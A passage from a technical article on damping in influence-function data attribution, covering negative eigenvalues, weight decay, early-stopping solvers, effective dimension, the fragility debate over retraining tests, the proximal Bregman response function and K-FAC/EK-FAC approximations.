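| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.019 | −10 |
| 0.021 | +10 |
| 0.1 | +0.125 |

Raising λ from zero moves the denominator toward zero, so the term grows in magnitude. At λ = 0.02 the denominator is zero and the term is undefined, and beyond that the term has the opposite sign. The term is smaller in magnitude than it was without damping only when λ is above 0.04, twice the size of the negative eigenvalue, so damping that is too weak can be worse than no damping.

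When λ is above 0.02, the sign matches gradient descent, whereas the undamped formula gives the wrong sign when the curvature is negative. But the magnitude is still odd because damping gives downward-curving directions more weight than flat ones. At λ = 0.1, this direction has a weight of 12.5 and a perfectly flat one has a weight of 10.

In practice, the Hessian has many negative eigenvalues of different sizes, and the score has a pole wherever λ equals the magnitude of one of them. A λ below the largest of these magnitudes is likely to lie close to a pole, where a tiny change in λ can reverse the sign of a large term. To avoid all the poles, λ must be well above that largest magnitude. In the ResNet-18 that Ghorbani and colleagues measured on ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues had nearly the same total magnitude as the positive ones. If the two are also spread similarly, a λ large enough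 to avoid the poles will exceed most of the positive eigenvalues.

The Gauss-Newton matrix G has no negative eigenvalues, so for every λ above zero, G + λI is positive definite and the resulting score has no poles. This is one reason recent papers, including those by Heo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, damp G instead of H. The guarantee depends on how one splits the loss into outer and inner functions. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* that a split with a non-convex outer function still gives a valid approximation to the Hessian, but one that may be indefinite. A small λ then no longer ensures that G + λI has an inverse.

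### Weight decay and ridge penalties

Weight decay adds ½δ‖θ‖² to the training objective, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. In linear and kernel regression, this term is called a ridge penalty. Its second derivative is δ in every direction, so it adds δ to the diagonal of the data loss's Hessian, just as damping would. But weight decay acts during training, so it also moves the minimum, which changes the gradients and eigenvalues computed there. Damping is added after training and doesn't change the trained parameters. This is true even when λ is interpreted as a penalty on distance from those parameters, an interpretation that *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) derives.

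If the model was trained with a penalty of strength δ, the Hessian should include the δ term. In *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) trained small networks on three tabular datasets with δ = 0.01 until the gradient norm was at most about one millionth. They then inverted the exact Hessian of the penalized objective. For comparison, they also used the Gauss-Newton matrix with damping λ = 0.01, which restores the penalty's curvature.

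The smallest Hessian eigenvalues were positive but tiny, from about 0.0001 to 0.0009. Subtracting the penalty's 0.01 leaves values between −0.0099 and −0.0091, so the data loss alone curved downward in at least one direction at these minima. Leaving the penalty out of the Hessian would have meant inverting an indefinite matrix. In general, if the penalty adds curvature δ, the data loss can have curvature as low as −δ at a minimum of the penalized objective. Optimizers such as AdamW complicate the correction because they shrink the weights directly, outside the scaled gradient step, so the curvature that matches their weight decay varies by direction.

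Reducing damping gives more weight to every direction with non-negative curvature, but weakening the penalty used in training can make influence disappear. Geertsema and Geertsema show this for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities between inputs and has a ridge penalty. For squared loss, they prove that a training example's influence on a prediction is the example's residual (its target minus the fitted value) multiplied by how much the prediction responds to a change in that target. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, the model comes to fit every training target exactly, so the residuals go to zero. Every influence score then goes to zero too, because the response to changed targets stays finite.

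The simplest example has one parameter θ, one training point with target 1, and the objective ½(θ − 1)² + ½δθ². The minimum is at 1/(1 + δ), the residual is δ/(1 + δ) and the Hessian is 1 + δ, so the point's influence on θ is δ/(1 + δ)². Retraining with δ = 0.01 instead of δ = 0.1 lowers the influence from 0.083 to 0.0098. Adding damping of 0.1 to the Hessian of the model trained at δ = 0.1, without retraining, lowers it only to 0.076.

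The vanishing score is correct for small reweightings, because an interpolating model fits every target exactly, whatever its weight. But it does not predict the effect of deleting a point. Removing the only training point moves θ from nearly 1 to zero, however weak the penalty is. Changing λ cannot fix this, because the gradient in the numerator has vanished.

### Cutting off instead of damping

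A pseudo-inverse with cutoff c gives a direction its full weight of 1/h if its curvature h is above c, and no weight otherwise. Damping barely changes the weights of directions with curvature far above λ and greatly reduces those of flat directions, but the flattest directions still have the largest weights, close to 1/λ. In the two-direction example, a cutoff of 0.1 gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.2, while damping with λ = 0.1 gives them 0.91 and 0.64. Both methods rank A above B, but the scores are closer together under damping.

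A cutoff also makes scores jump. B's score drops from 5.2 to 0.2 as c passes 0.01. If the spectrum has no gap for c, any cutoff will keep some directions and drop others that have almost the same curvature.

The choice between the methods makes no difference in directions where G has exactly zero curvature, because the training gradients have no component along them. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) shows that the same holds for the empirical Fisher, the average outer product of the training gradients. The query gradient's components along these directions add nothing to the score at any λ, and as λ goes to zero, the damped score approaches the pseudo-inverse score.

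Methods such as TRAK save memory by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix that compresses it to m numbers, then building and inverting the curvature matrix in the compressed space. This random projection mixes the zero-curvature directions with the others, so components of the query gradient that would otherwise be irrelevant affect the score. Hu and colleagues' bound on this effect grows as 1/λ² when the damping λ is small.

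A small λ can also amplify rounding errors. Mlodozeniec and colleagues applied TRAK to 5,000 images, with each gradient compressed to 32,768 numbers. An empirical Fisher built from 5,000 gradients has at most 5,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 27,768 are zero. With their default λ of 10⁻⁹ for this method, the inverse multiplies any rounding error along those zero-eigenvalue directions by a billion. They found that storing the compressed gradients in half precision made the results significantly worse, which is consistent with amplified rounding errors, but they did not test that explanation.

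Discarding directions with small but nonzero eigenvalues, by contrast, loses information. Wang and colleagues tested this on networks trained on two small image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They computed scores with λ = 0.0001, keeping only directions with eigenvalues above a cutoff, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001 by factors of ten. They used approximate eigenvectors from EK-FAC because they couldn't feasibly compute the true ones. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell substantially as they raised the cutoff. This is evidence against removing flat directions, but it doesn't show how strongly to damp them.

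### Solvers that stop early

An iterative solver adds damping that appears nowhere in its settings. To solve Hs = ∇f, start from s = 0 and repeat the step

s ← s − η(Hs − ∇f)

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηh. After T steps the solver has therefore given that direction the weight

(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ) / h

where the superscript T is a power. When ηTh is large and the process converges, this is 1/h. When ηTh is small, it is close to ηT whatever the curvature, so ηT is a ceiling in the same way that 1/λ is. Stopping after T steps thus acts like damping of 1/(ηT). If the solver already includes an explicit λ, the total is roughly λ + 1/(ηT), as Wang and colleagues show. After many steps, the two kinds of weight differ by at most about 30 percent at any non-negative curvature.

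The table compares the weights when all three methods have the same scale, 0.01.

| Curvature h | No damping | Damping, λ = 0.01 | Cutoff at 0.01 | 100 steps of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 33 | 50 | 43 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 67 | 0 | 79 |
| 0 | undefined | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| −0.02 | −50 | −100 | 0 | 312 |

Hidden damping can be large. The usual convergence condition keeps the step size below 1/(σ + λ), where σ is the largest eigenvalue, so hidden damping is at least (σ + λ)/T after T steps. For Mistral 7B at λ = 5, Klochkov and Liu recommend at least 2,000 steps. At their step size, a flat direction reaches 83 percent of its final weight after 2,000 steps, which is the final weight it would have with λ = 6. After 200 steps it reaches only 16 percent, equivalent to λ of about 31. Two people who both report λ = 5 may therefore have computed different scores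 if they ran different numbers of steps.

Wang and colleagues found that in their digit and clothing classifiers, the solver converged first in the steep directions, and LDS kept rising as the solver worked through the flatter ones. To correct this, they multiply each step by the inverse of a damped EK-FAC matrix. If EK-FAC's eigenvalues were exactly right, the error would shrink at the same rate in every direction, and stopping early would no longer leave the flat ones less accurate. In practice, their solver usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

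The same weights also describe actual training. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, run T steps of gradient descent from the trained model with one example's weight slightly raised, and again with it slightly lowered. To first order, half the difference between the two sets of final parameters is the reweighting times the T-step filter applied to the example's gradient. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* adds that for a general network, differentiating through the training steps matches the truncated series only if training starts at a stationary point. Under that condition, a limited amount of further training would produce the hidden damping.

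Ma and Nyarko tested their method on a digit classifier with 110,000 parameters. Agreement with retraining rose sharply over roughly the first 200 steps and then leveled off. At a step size of 0.03, which gave the steadiest improvement, 200 steps amount to hidden damping of about 0.17. The evidence for this agreement comes almost entirely from the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which reached 0.49. The correlation with leave-one-out retraining was only about 0.02.

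Early stopping weights negative eigenvalues differently from explicit damping. Under early stopping, the weight for h below zero is ((1 + η|h|)ᵀ − 1)/|h|. This weight is always positive, so its sign matches gradient descent, and it has no pole. But it grows exponentially with T, as the truncated LiSSA series does.

Ma and Nyarko add an explicit damping term λ to make the iterative method converge. This works only if λ exceeds the magnitude of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue. Otherwise, the iterative and exact methods differ even in the sign of the influence score.

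### Effective dimension

A direction with curvature h keeps the fraction h/(h + λ) of its undamped weight. The sum of these fractions over all directions is the effective dimension:

d(λ) = Σⱼ hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ)

The effective dimension of a matrix without negative eigenvalues equals its rank at λ = 0 and falls toward zero as λ grows. In the two-direction example, it is 1.9 at λ = 0.001 and 1.0 at λ = 0.1. This drop corresponds to the loss of the flat direction, which had put A ahead of B.

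Effective dimension counts the directions that damping leaves unsuppressed, but a suppressed direction can still supply most of a score. At λ = 0.1, the flat direction adds only 0.09 to the effective dimension but supplies 71 percent of B's score. Suppression is relative to a direction's undamped weight, and the flat direction's was so large that a small fraction of it is still large.

Without a gap in the spectrum, the directions below λ can also contribute more to the effective dimension than those above it. Suppose the eigenvalues for a model with 168 million parameters fell in proportion to 1/rank throughout the spectrum, close to the rate that Meterez and colleagues measured for G in part of it. If 100,000 of the eigenvalues were above λ, the effective dimension would be about 740,000. Making λ ten times larger would reduce the effective dimension to about 97,000. The shape of the spectrum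 would give no reason to choose one value of λ in this range over another.

The effective dimension d(λ) is mainly useful for deciding how far to compress gradients. Hu and colleagues prove that without damping, a random projection preserves all scores between gradients in the span of the curved directions only if it keeps at least as many numbers as the rank of the curvature matrix. With damping, keeping a number proportional to d(λ)/ε² is enough, where ε is the permitted error relative to the scale of the undamped scores.

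In tests on three image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each, the rank could be as high as 5,000, but the eigenvalues fell off quickly, so d(λ) was often much smaller than that. The error began to fall once the projection size was on the order of d(λ), but coming close to the best attainable LDS required a projection size 10 to 100 times d(λ). Heavier damping permits smaller projections, but the λ with the smallest projection error was generally not the one that best predicted retraining. An intermediate λ typically predicted it best.

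### The units of λ

A value of λ means nothing without the scale of the matrix it joins. Some programs average the curvature over the n training examples and others sum it. The summed matrix is n times the averaged one, so

(nH + λI)⁻¹ = (1/n) (H + (λ/n) I)⁻¹

The factor 1/n in front multiplies all scores equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. But inside the brackets, λ has become λ/n, so a damping value for the summed matrix must be n times as large to have the same effect.

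TRAK's public code adds λ to the summed matrix, while the code by Mlodozeniec and colleagues adds it to the average, so they divided TRAK's values by n, the number of training examples, before plotting the two together. Their default λ for K-FAC, 10⁻⁸, is equivalent to 0.0005 in the summed convention for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and 0.00005 for their subset of 5,000. Copying a λ from a program that sums into one that averages would make the damping 50,000 times too strong on CIFAR-10.

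The convention also determines how the effect of a fixed λ changes as the dataset grows. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates influence by sampling parameters near the trained ones. A constant called the localization strength keeps the samples close and, to leading order, acts as λ. It is added to a Hessian that grows in proportion to n, so with ten times as much data, the same localization strength is a tenth as large relative to the curvature.

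Several other choices rescale the curvature in the same way:

- Squared loss written without the factor ½ has twice the curvature. Geertsema and Geertsema use this form for one of their datasets.
- Summing a language model's loss over the tokens of a sequence multiplies the curvature by the number of tokens, compared with averaging over them.
- A random projection to m numbers multiplies the curvature by m if its entries have variance 1 rather than 1/m.

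Setting λ to a fixed multiple of the matrix's mean eigenvalue keeps the relative strength of damping the same when every eigenvalue is multiplied by the same factor. It does not help when one layer's weights change scale relative to the others, as they can under batch normalization. If the curvature matrix treats layers separately, as in K-FAC, setting each layer's λ from its own mean eigenvalue solves that problem too.

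## The view that damping is a harmless numerical repair

The oldest justification for damping is that it repairs a minor numerical problem. On this view, training stopped a little early, so some of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero or slightly negative, whereas at a true minimum they would be positive. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes these eigenvalues positive and barely changes the large ones. The matrix can then be inverted, and the scores still roughly estimate the effect of removing a training example.

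### The argument and its first test

Koh and Liang start from parameters θ̃ that are near a minimum but not at one. They replace the loss with a quadratic around θ̃ and add λ to its curvature if H has negative eigenvalues. Averaged over the training set, the quadratic is

J̃(θ) = J(θ̃) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀ(H + λI)d

where d = θ − θ̃ and g is the gradient at θ̃. If λ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, this quadratic has a single minimum. Adding ε times the linear part of example z's loss moves that minimum by exactly −ε(H + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ̃). The damped score is therefore correct for the quadratic, and what remains uncertain is how well the quadratic stands in for the network.

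Koh and Liang support the substitution with their Newton-step argument for models that have not converged. But that argument uses H without λ, so the added constant still needs experimental support.

For that experiment they trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits, keeping it small because they had to retrain it repeatedly. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 full-batch steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added a damping term of λ = 0.01. They picked a misclassified test image, used conjugate gradient to estimate each training example's influence on its loss, and took the 100 examples with the largest influence. They then removed each of these separately, trained for 30,000 more steps from the existing parameters and recorded the change in the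 test image's loss. The predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

This is good evidence that damped scores from an indefinite Hessian can be informative. It is weaker evidence that the damping did no harm, because Koh and Liang report only one value of λ for this network. Pearson correlation is also unaffected by any shift or rescaling that applies equally to all examples. It is reasonable to ignore a shift here, since further training changes the test loss whichever example is left out. But if damping shrank all the scores by the same factor, the correlation would not show it.

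The retraining procedure may also have favored damped scores. Each run started at θ̃ and lasted only 6 percent as long as the original training. In that time, parameters may move little along the flat directions that damping suppresses.

### The same argument in RelatIF

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) mainly addresses a different defect: outliers and mislabeled examples often get the highest influence scores for many unrelated queries. The method divides each score by a measure of the example's effect on the whole model. One version uses the length of H⁻¹∇L as this measure, so damping affects both the numerator and the denominator.

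In an appendix they defend damping much as Koh and Liang do. They say that if training has not fully converged, one can add λI to the Hessian, which makes the quadratic approximation convex. They describe this as equivalent to L2 regularization (the penalty used in weight decay). They cite Koh and Liang's experiment as evidence that the scores remain meaningful, and add their own leave-one-out test comparing scores from the exact Hessian, the iterative solver LiSSA and the identity matrix in place of the Hessian. On AlexNet, a larger image classifier, only LiSSA was computationally feasible. They added a small damping constant for every model and report that scores from the exact Hessian and LiSSA correlated highly with retraining.

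They make no such claim for the identity matrix, which ranks examples as extremely heavy damping would. The test therefore supports light damping over extremely heavy damping, but it does not show how much damping is harmless.

Elsewhere in the paper, they did not always use small constants. They set λ to 0.001 for logistic regression on digits and for the last layer of a recurrent network that classifies surnames by language, but to 0.1 for a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 24,234 parameters. They did not explain the hundredfold difference. If this classifier's spectrum resembles those measured for other image classifiers, 0.1 exceeds the curvature in nearly every direction and does much more than lift a few defective eigenvalues.

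### Basu, Pope and Feizi's challenge

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether Koh and Liang's result would hold for other networks. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. It had one hidden layer of five ReLU units and classified iris flowers into three species from four measurements. They trained it for 60,000 steps on the full training set and chose the test flower with the highest loss. They then removed the most influential 16.6 percent of training flowers one at a time, each time retraining for 7,500 steps from the trained parameters.

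The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 for the network trained with weight decay and 0.508 for the network trained without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so damping of 0.001 was added to make it invertible. The predicted sizes of the parameter changes were also much further from the sizes found by retraining.

Agreement worsened as the networks grew. It had dropped considerably by a depth of 8, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Stronger weight decay improved agreement in deeper networks. In one case, increasing it from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

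Basu and colleagues then tested standard image classifiers, using a stochastic solver because the exact Hessian was infeasible to compute. For the test image with the highest loss, they removed each of the 40 most influential training images in turn and retrained. The table gives the Spearman correlations. The small CNN follows Koh and Liang's design, and weight decay, where used, was 0.001.

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
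|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Koh and Liang's result held up for their own kind of network only with weight decay. Even then, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and it was much lower for training examples with modest influence scores than for those with the highest scores. However, three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without weight decay.

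On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gave correlations below 0.15 for both test images. This failure is harder to interpret because two more epochs of training, with no images deleted, changed the loss on one of the test images by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of deleting one training image out of 1.2 million.

### What the exact Hessian rules out

The iris experiment is the most useful of these for judging damping, because Basu and colleagues could invert the matrix directly. The correlation of 0.508 therefore cannot be the result of an iterative solver stopping too early or using batches that were too small. When they also ran the stochastic solver on iris networks, it lowered the correlations only marginally, though by more in deeper networks.

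Direct inversion does not rule out damping as a cause, because the inverted matrix, H + 0.001I, includes the damping term. Even an exact inverse of that matrix is not the inverse of H. Bae and colleagues list damping and solver error separately in their five-part breakdown of the error.

The experiment does not show that damping caused the drop, either. Unlike the run that scored 0.97, the run that scored 0.508 was trained without weight decay and used damping in the score. Separating the two effects would require varying λ while keeping the trained network fixed, but Basu and colleagues report only one value of λ.

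The claim that damping is equivalent to L2 regularization is weak when the damping is added only after training. Suppose the training loss has curvature 0.001 along some direction. A training penalty that adds another 0.001 halves the movement along that direction, both in the score's prediction and in a network retrained with the same penalty. If λ = 0.001 is added after training, the predicted movement halves but the actual movement does not, because the network is retrained without the penalty. Damping barely changes the prediction along directions of high curvature, so the mismatch can change the ranking of training examples as well as the scale of their scores.

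The damping in the iris experiment may also have been too weak. At λ = 0.001, a nearly flat direction can have a weight of almost 1,000. The retraining runs lasted only 7,500 steps, an eighth of the original training, and may not have moved the parameters as far as such a weight implies. But Basu and colleagues checked their procedure against retraining from scratch and found similar correlations, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

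Weak regularization can also make scores inaccurate without any damping. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, found this in very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss and a weak penalty on distance from the initial parameters. They analyzed the exact inverse Hessian of the penalized objective, so neither solver error nor damping added after training caused the inaccuracy.

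Their formulas suggest why. The influence score is proportional to the network's error on example z after training on z, whereas the actual effect of deleting z depends on the error the network would make on z if it had never trained on it. With a weak penalty, the first error is close to zero, as in the one-parameter ridge example, while the second may be large. The ratio between the two errors varies across examples, which distorts the ranking of examples.

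Zhang and Zhang's theorems concern networks far wider than five units, so they offer only a possible explanation of the iris result. Still, they show that the benefit of weight decay does not by itself prove that damping is at fault.

### The reply from repeated experiments

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the tests might be at fault. They repeated the iris experiments 50 times, compared networks of different sizes using analysis of variance, and found that neither width nor depth had a significant effect on the correlation. They attributed the trends that Basu and colleagues had reported to a lack of statistical testing.

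They also objected to how such studies measure accuracy. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.85 in both an iris network, where the two matched apart from their scale, and an MNIST network, where they clearly did not. They were also concerned about retraining from the existing parameters. The test loss settled smoothly in the iris network but jumped sharply in the MNIST one, and they took the jump as a sign that the parameters had left the original minimum.

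But their iris experiments were not an exact replication. They used a damping constant of 0.01, ten times the value Basu and colleagues added, and a stochastic solver instead of the exact Hessian. They also computed scores from the last layer's parameters alone and retrained only that layer.

That last choice matters most for damping, because restricting the scores to the last layer removes the indefiniteness that damping is supposed to repair. A network's outputs are linear in its last-layer weights, so with a convex loss the Hessian for those weights has no negative eigenvalues. The lack of a depth effect in this setting is therefore weak evidence about scores computed from a whole network.

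Epifano and colleagues' own results also support much of the challenge. Regularized models still had more accurate scores, and Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over each weight, had the most accurate. In larger models the correlations fell sharply. Across MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation, even though they trained every model with regularization. They acknowledge that this agrees with the earlier findings. Bae and colleagues, using a different method, also found no strong relationship between depth and agreement with retraining, but found that weight decay improved agreement. These results cast doubt on the claim about depth in tiny networks, but not on the poor agreement in many larger networks.

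Epifano and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that the scores are inaccurate, since the validation procedures are flawed. But discarding those procedures would weaken the case for damping too, because Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 also came from retraining a digit classifier from its existing parameters. Epifano and colleagues also could not determine exactly where or why the procedures fail, so we cannot use their criticism to decide which of the earlier results to keep.

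### What researchers accept now

These experiments used networks far smaller than current language models. The iris network had about 40 parameters, Koh and Liang's had 2,616, and the ResNet-50 had about 25 million. Their correlations are therefore poor guides to the accuracy of scores for today's models. The dispute's lasting contribution is the distinction between a score that is useful and one that predicts retraining.

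Surveys no longer treat damping as neutral. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), for example, lists it as a separate source of error. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) accepts that some reported failures depend on the evaluation protocol, but still calls classical scores often unreliable for deep, non-convex models. Damping may not be the main cause, since Wang and colleagues name two other large contributors, incomplete convergence and the assumption that retraining starts from the final parameters.

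Recent papers that use damping therefore justify it differently. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) regard the classical formula as undefined when the Hessian is singular or indefinite, although an indefinite matrix may still be invertible. They use the damped Gauss-Newton matrix and interpret the score as the answer to a modified training problem, as Grosse and colleagues did for large language models in 2023.

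Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, likewise state that the standard fixes move the score's target away from the effect of leaving one example out. To test whether the scores are still useful in practice, they trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether high scores went to those sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, though they did not always contain the construction or fact itself.

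This supports the more modest half of the original view, that the scores can remain useful when the theory's assumptions fail, but it does not show that any particular amount of damping is harmless. One of the three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues tested ignores curvature entirely, as happens in the limit of very heavy damping. A list of relevant examples is therefore weak evidence that λ was well chosen.

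## The view that damping changes the question

Bae and colleagues agree that damped influence scores often predict retraining poorly in neural networks, but they show that a damped score is the exact first-order answer to a different problem. In this problem, the model readjusts to the new weight of a training example while a penalty of strength λ holds it near its trained parameters.

### The proximal derivation

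Suppose training has reached a minimum θ*. Give example z a small extra weight ε, as before, and add λ/2 times the squared distance from θ*:

θ(ε) = argmin of J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²

At ε = 0 the minimizer is still θ*, because the penalty is zero there and positive everywhere else. For small ε, the gradient of the whole objective is zero at the minimizer:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) + λ(θ(ε) − θ*) = 0

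Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 leaves

(H + λI) θ′(0) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so θ′(0) = −(H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The product of ∇f and this velocity is the damped influence score. Koh and Liang derived the same formula from a quadratic approximation to the loss, so they needed evidence that the approximation was close enough. Here J is the actual training loss, and the only approximation is using a derivative to estimate the effect of a finite change in weight. If θ* is a saddle, the derivation still works as long as λ exceeds the magnitude of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue.

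The penalty also determines effects that the original problem leaves undetermined. In the earlier example with θ = α + β, extra weight on the data point (1, 4) had no determinate effect on α alone. With the penalty, α and β both rise at the rate 2/(4 + λ), because raising them equally is the shortest move in parameter space that produces a given rise in their sum.

Early stopping acts much like damping, so Bae and colleagues also interpret the penalized problem as a limited amount of further training from θ*.

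### What the Gauss-Newton matrix adds

Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. If one then deletes z and continues training, the parameters move partly because z is gone and partly because training has resumed. The same effect made the ImageNet test by Basu and colleagues harder to interpret.

To remove this drift, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with one that the trained model already minimizes. Let ℓ be an example's loss as a function of the network's outputs u, and let uˢ be the outputs at the trained parameters θˢ. The replacement is the Bregman divergence, the height of the loss above its tangent at uˢ:

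D(u, uˢ) = ℓ(u) − ℓ(uˢ) − ∇ℓ(uˢ)ᵀ(u − uˢ)

If ℓ is convex, D is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed. For squared loss it equals ½(u − uˢ)². For cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new predicted probabilities are from the old ones. The training labels cancel in both cases, so the objective is lowest when the model keeps its own predictions, right or wrong. The full problem is

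θ(ε) = argmin of the average of D + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Bae and colleagues call its solution, as a function of ε, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

The curvature at θˢ is now the Gauss-Newton matrix G, without further approximation, because the residual curvature R is zero. R weights the network's second derivatives by its output errors. In the new objective, the gradient of D with respect to the outputs takes the place of those errors, and it is zero at uˢ. The same steps as before then give θ′(0) = −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ), the form that Grosse and colleagues use for language models.

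In the two-parameter network from earlier, the output at w₁ = w₂ = 1.1 is 1.21 and the target is 1, so the original loss has curvature −0.21 along (1, −1). The new objective is ½(w₁w₂ − 1.21)², which has zero curvature along that direction. Any positive λ therefore makes its damped Hessian positive definite, whereas H needs a λ above 0.21.

For a model that is linear in its parameters and has reached a minimum, the new objective equals the old one minus a constant, so the replacement has no effect. The replacement matters to the extent that the network is nonlinear or training is unfinished.

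### How closely scores match each problem

To find out where scores and retraining diverge, Bae and colleagues changed the retraining problem one step at a time:

1. They started from the trained parameters instead of the original initialization.
2. They added the penalty with strength λ.
3. They replaced the training loss with the Bregman objective.
4. They replaced the network with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic.
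5. They solved the resulting linear system approximately, with LiSSA.

The paper measured each step by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data, averaged over 20 random deletions. Damping causes the second step, and the switch to the Bregman objective causes the third. In most networks, the last two steps changed the outputs at least ten times less than the first three. The influence scores were therefore close to the PBRF even where they were far from the results of retraining.

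They then varied λ for a small network with two hidden layers, trained on a tenth of MNIST. Raising λ made the score more accurate for the penalized problem. The solver error fell because the linear system became easier to solve, and the linearization error fell because the parameters stayed closer to θˢ. But raising λ also widened the gap between the penalized problem and ordinary retraining.

In a separate comparison, they correlated the predicted changes in test loss with the changes under each problem. All five networks used MNIST and λ = 0.001. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation.

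| Problem | Two-hidden-layer network | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the initialization | −0.55, 0.01 | −0.19, 0.12 | −0.16, −0.08 | 0.45, −0.07 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Retraining from the trained parameters | 0.22, 0.35 | 0.32, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.58 | −0.28, −0.51 | 0.02, 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.77 | 0.81, 0.76 |

The contrast is large, but the two retraining rows are noisy. With 20 deletions, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in magnitude to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level, and most of the correlations in those rows do not. The deleted examples were also chosen at random, whereas Koh and Liang, like Basu and colleagues, removed the examples with the highest scores, whose effects are easier to detect. In the PBRF row, LeNet has a Pearson correlation of 0.93 but a Spearman correlation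 of only 0.52, so the estimates can match a few large effects well while much of the ranking is wrong.

Grosse and colleagues also validated their method for language models against the PBRF. They used small regression and image models and a language model with 810 million parameters, for which they approximated the PBRF with many steps of Adam. Scores that used G matched the PBRF better than plain gradient dot products did, which is unsurprising because G is the curvature of the PBRF's own objective. They say they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of interest, and they expect it to miss large reorganizations of a model's internal representations.

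Agreement with the PBRF is also no guide to choosing λ. As λ grows, the modified problem allows less movement, and both the score and the true answer approach the gradient dot product divided by λ. A very large λ would therefore give nearly perfect agreement on a problem in which the model hardly changes.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

G is too large to store for a language model, so most studies at that scale approximate it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) or its corrected version, EK-FAC. Both rely on the fact that, under cross-entropy, G equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the average outer product of gradients computed with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The empirical Fisher uses the actual labels instead.

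For a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, K-FAC works as follows:

1. Treat each weight matrix separately, ignoring curvature between layers.
2. Run training examples through the network, draw labels from its predictions and backpropagate. Record each input a and the gradient g with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is then gaᵀ.
3. Average aaᵀ over the examples to get a matrix A, and average ggᵀ to get a matrix S.
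4. Approximate the layer's block of G by the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, a large matrix made of copies of S, each multiplied by one entry of A. This is exact if a and g are statistically independent.
5. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A and S. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from A and one from S, defines an eigenvector of the block, and its eigenvalue is the product αᵢσⱼ of theirs.
6. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient, express the gradient in these eigenvectors, divide each component by αᵢσⱼ + λ, and convert back.

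A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block of G has 16 trillion entries, while A and S together have 17 million. Damping enters only in the last step, so trying another λ does not require re-estimating A and S from the data.

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue αᵢσⱼ with the average squared component of the sampled gradients along the corresponding eigenvector. Computing these averages takes another pass over the data. The last step divides by the corrected eigenvalue plus λ.

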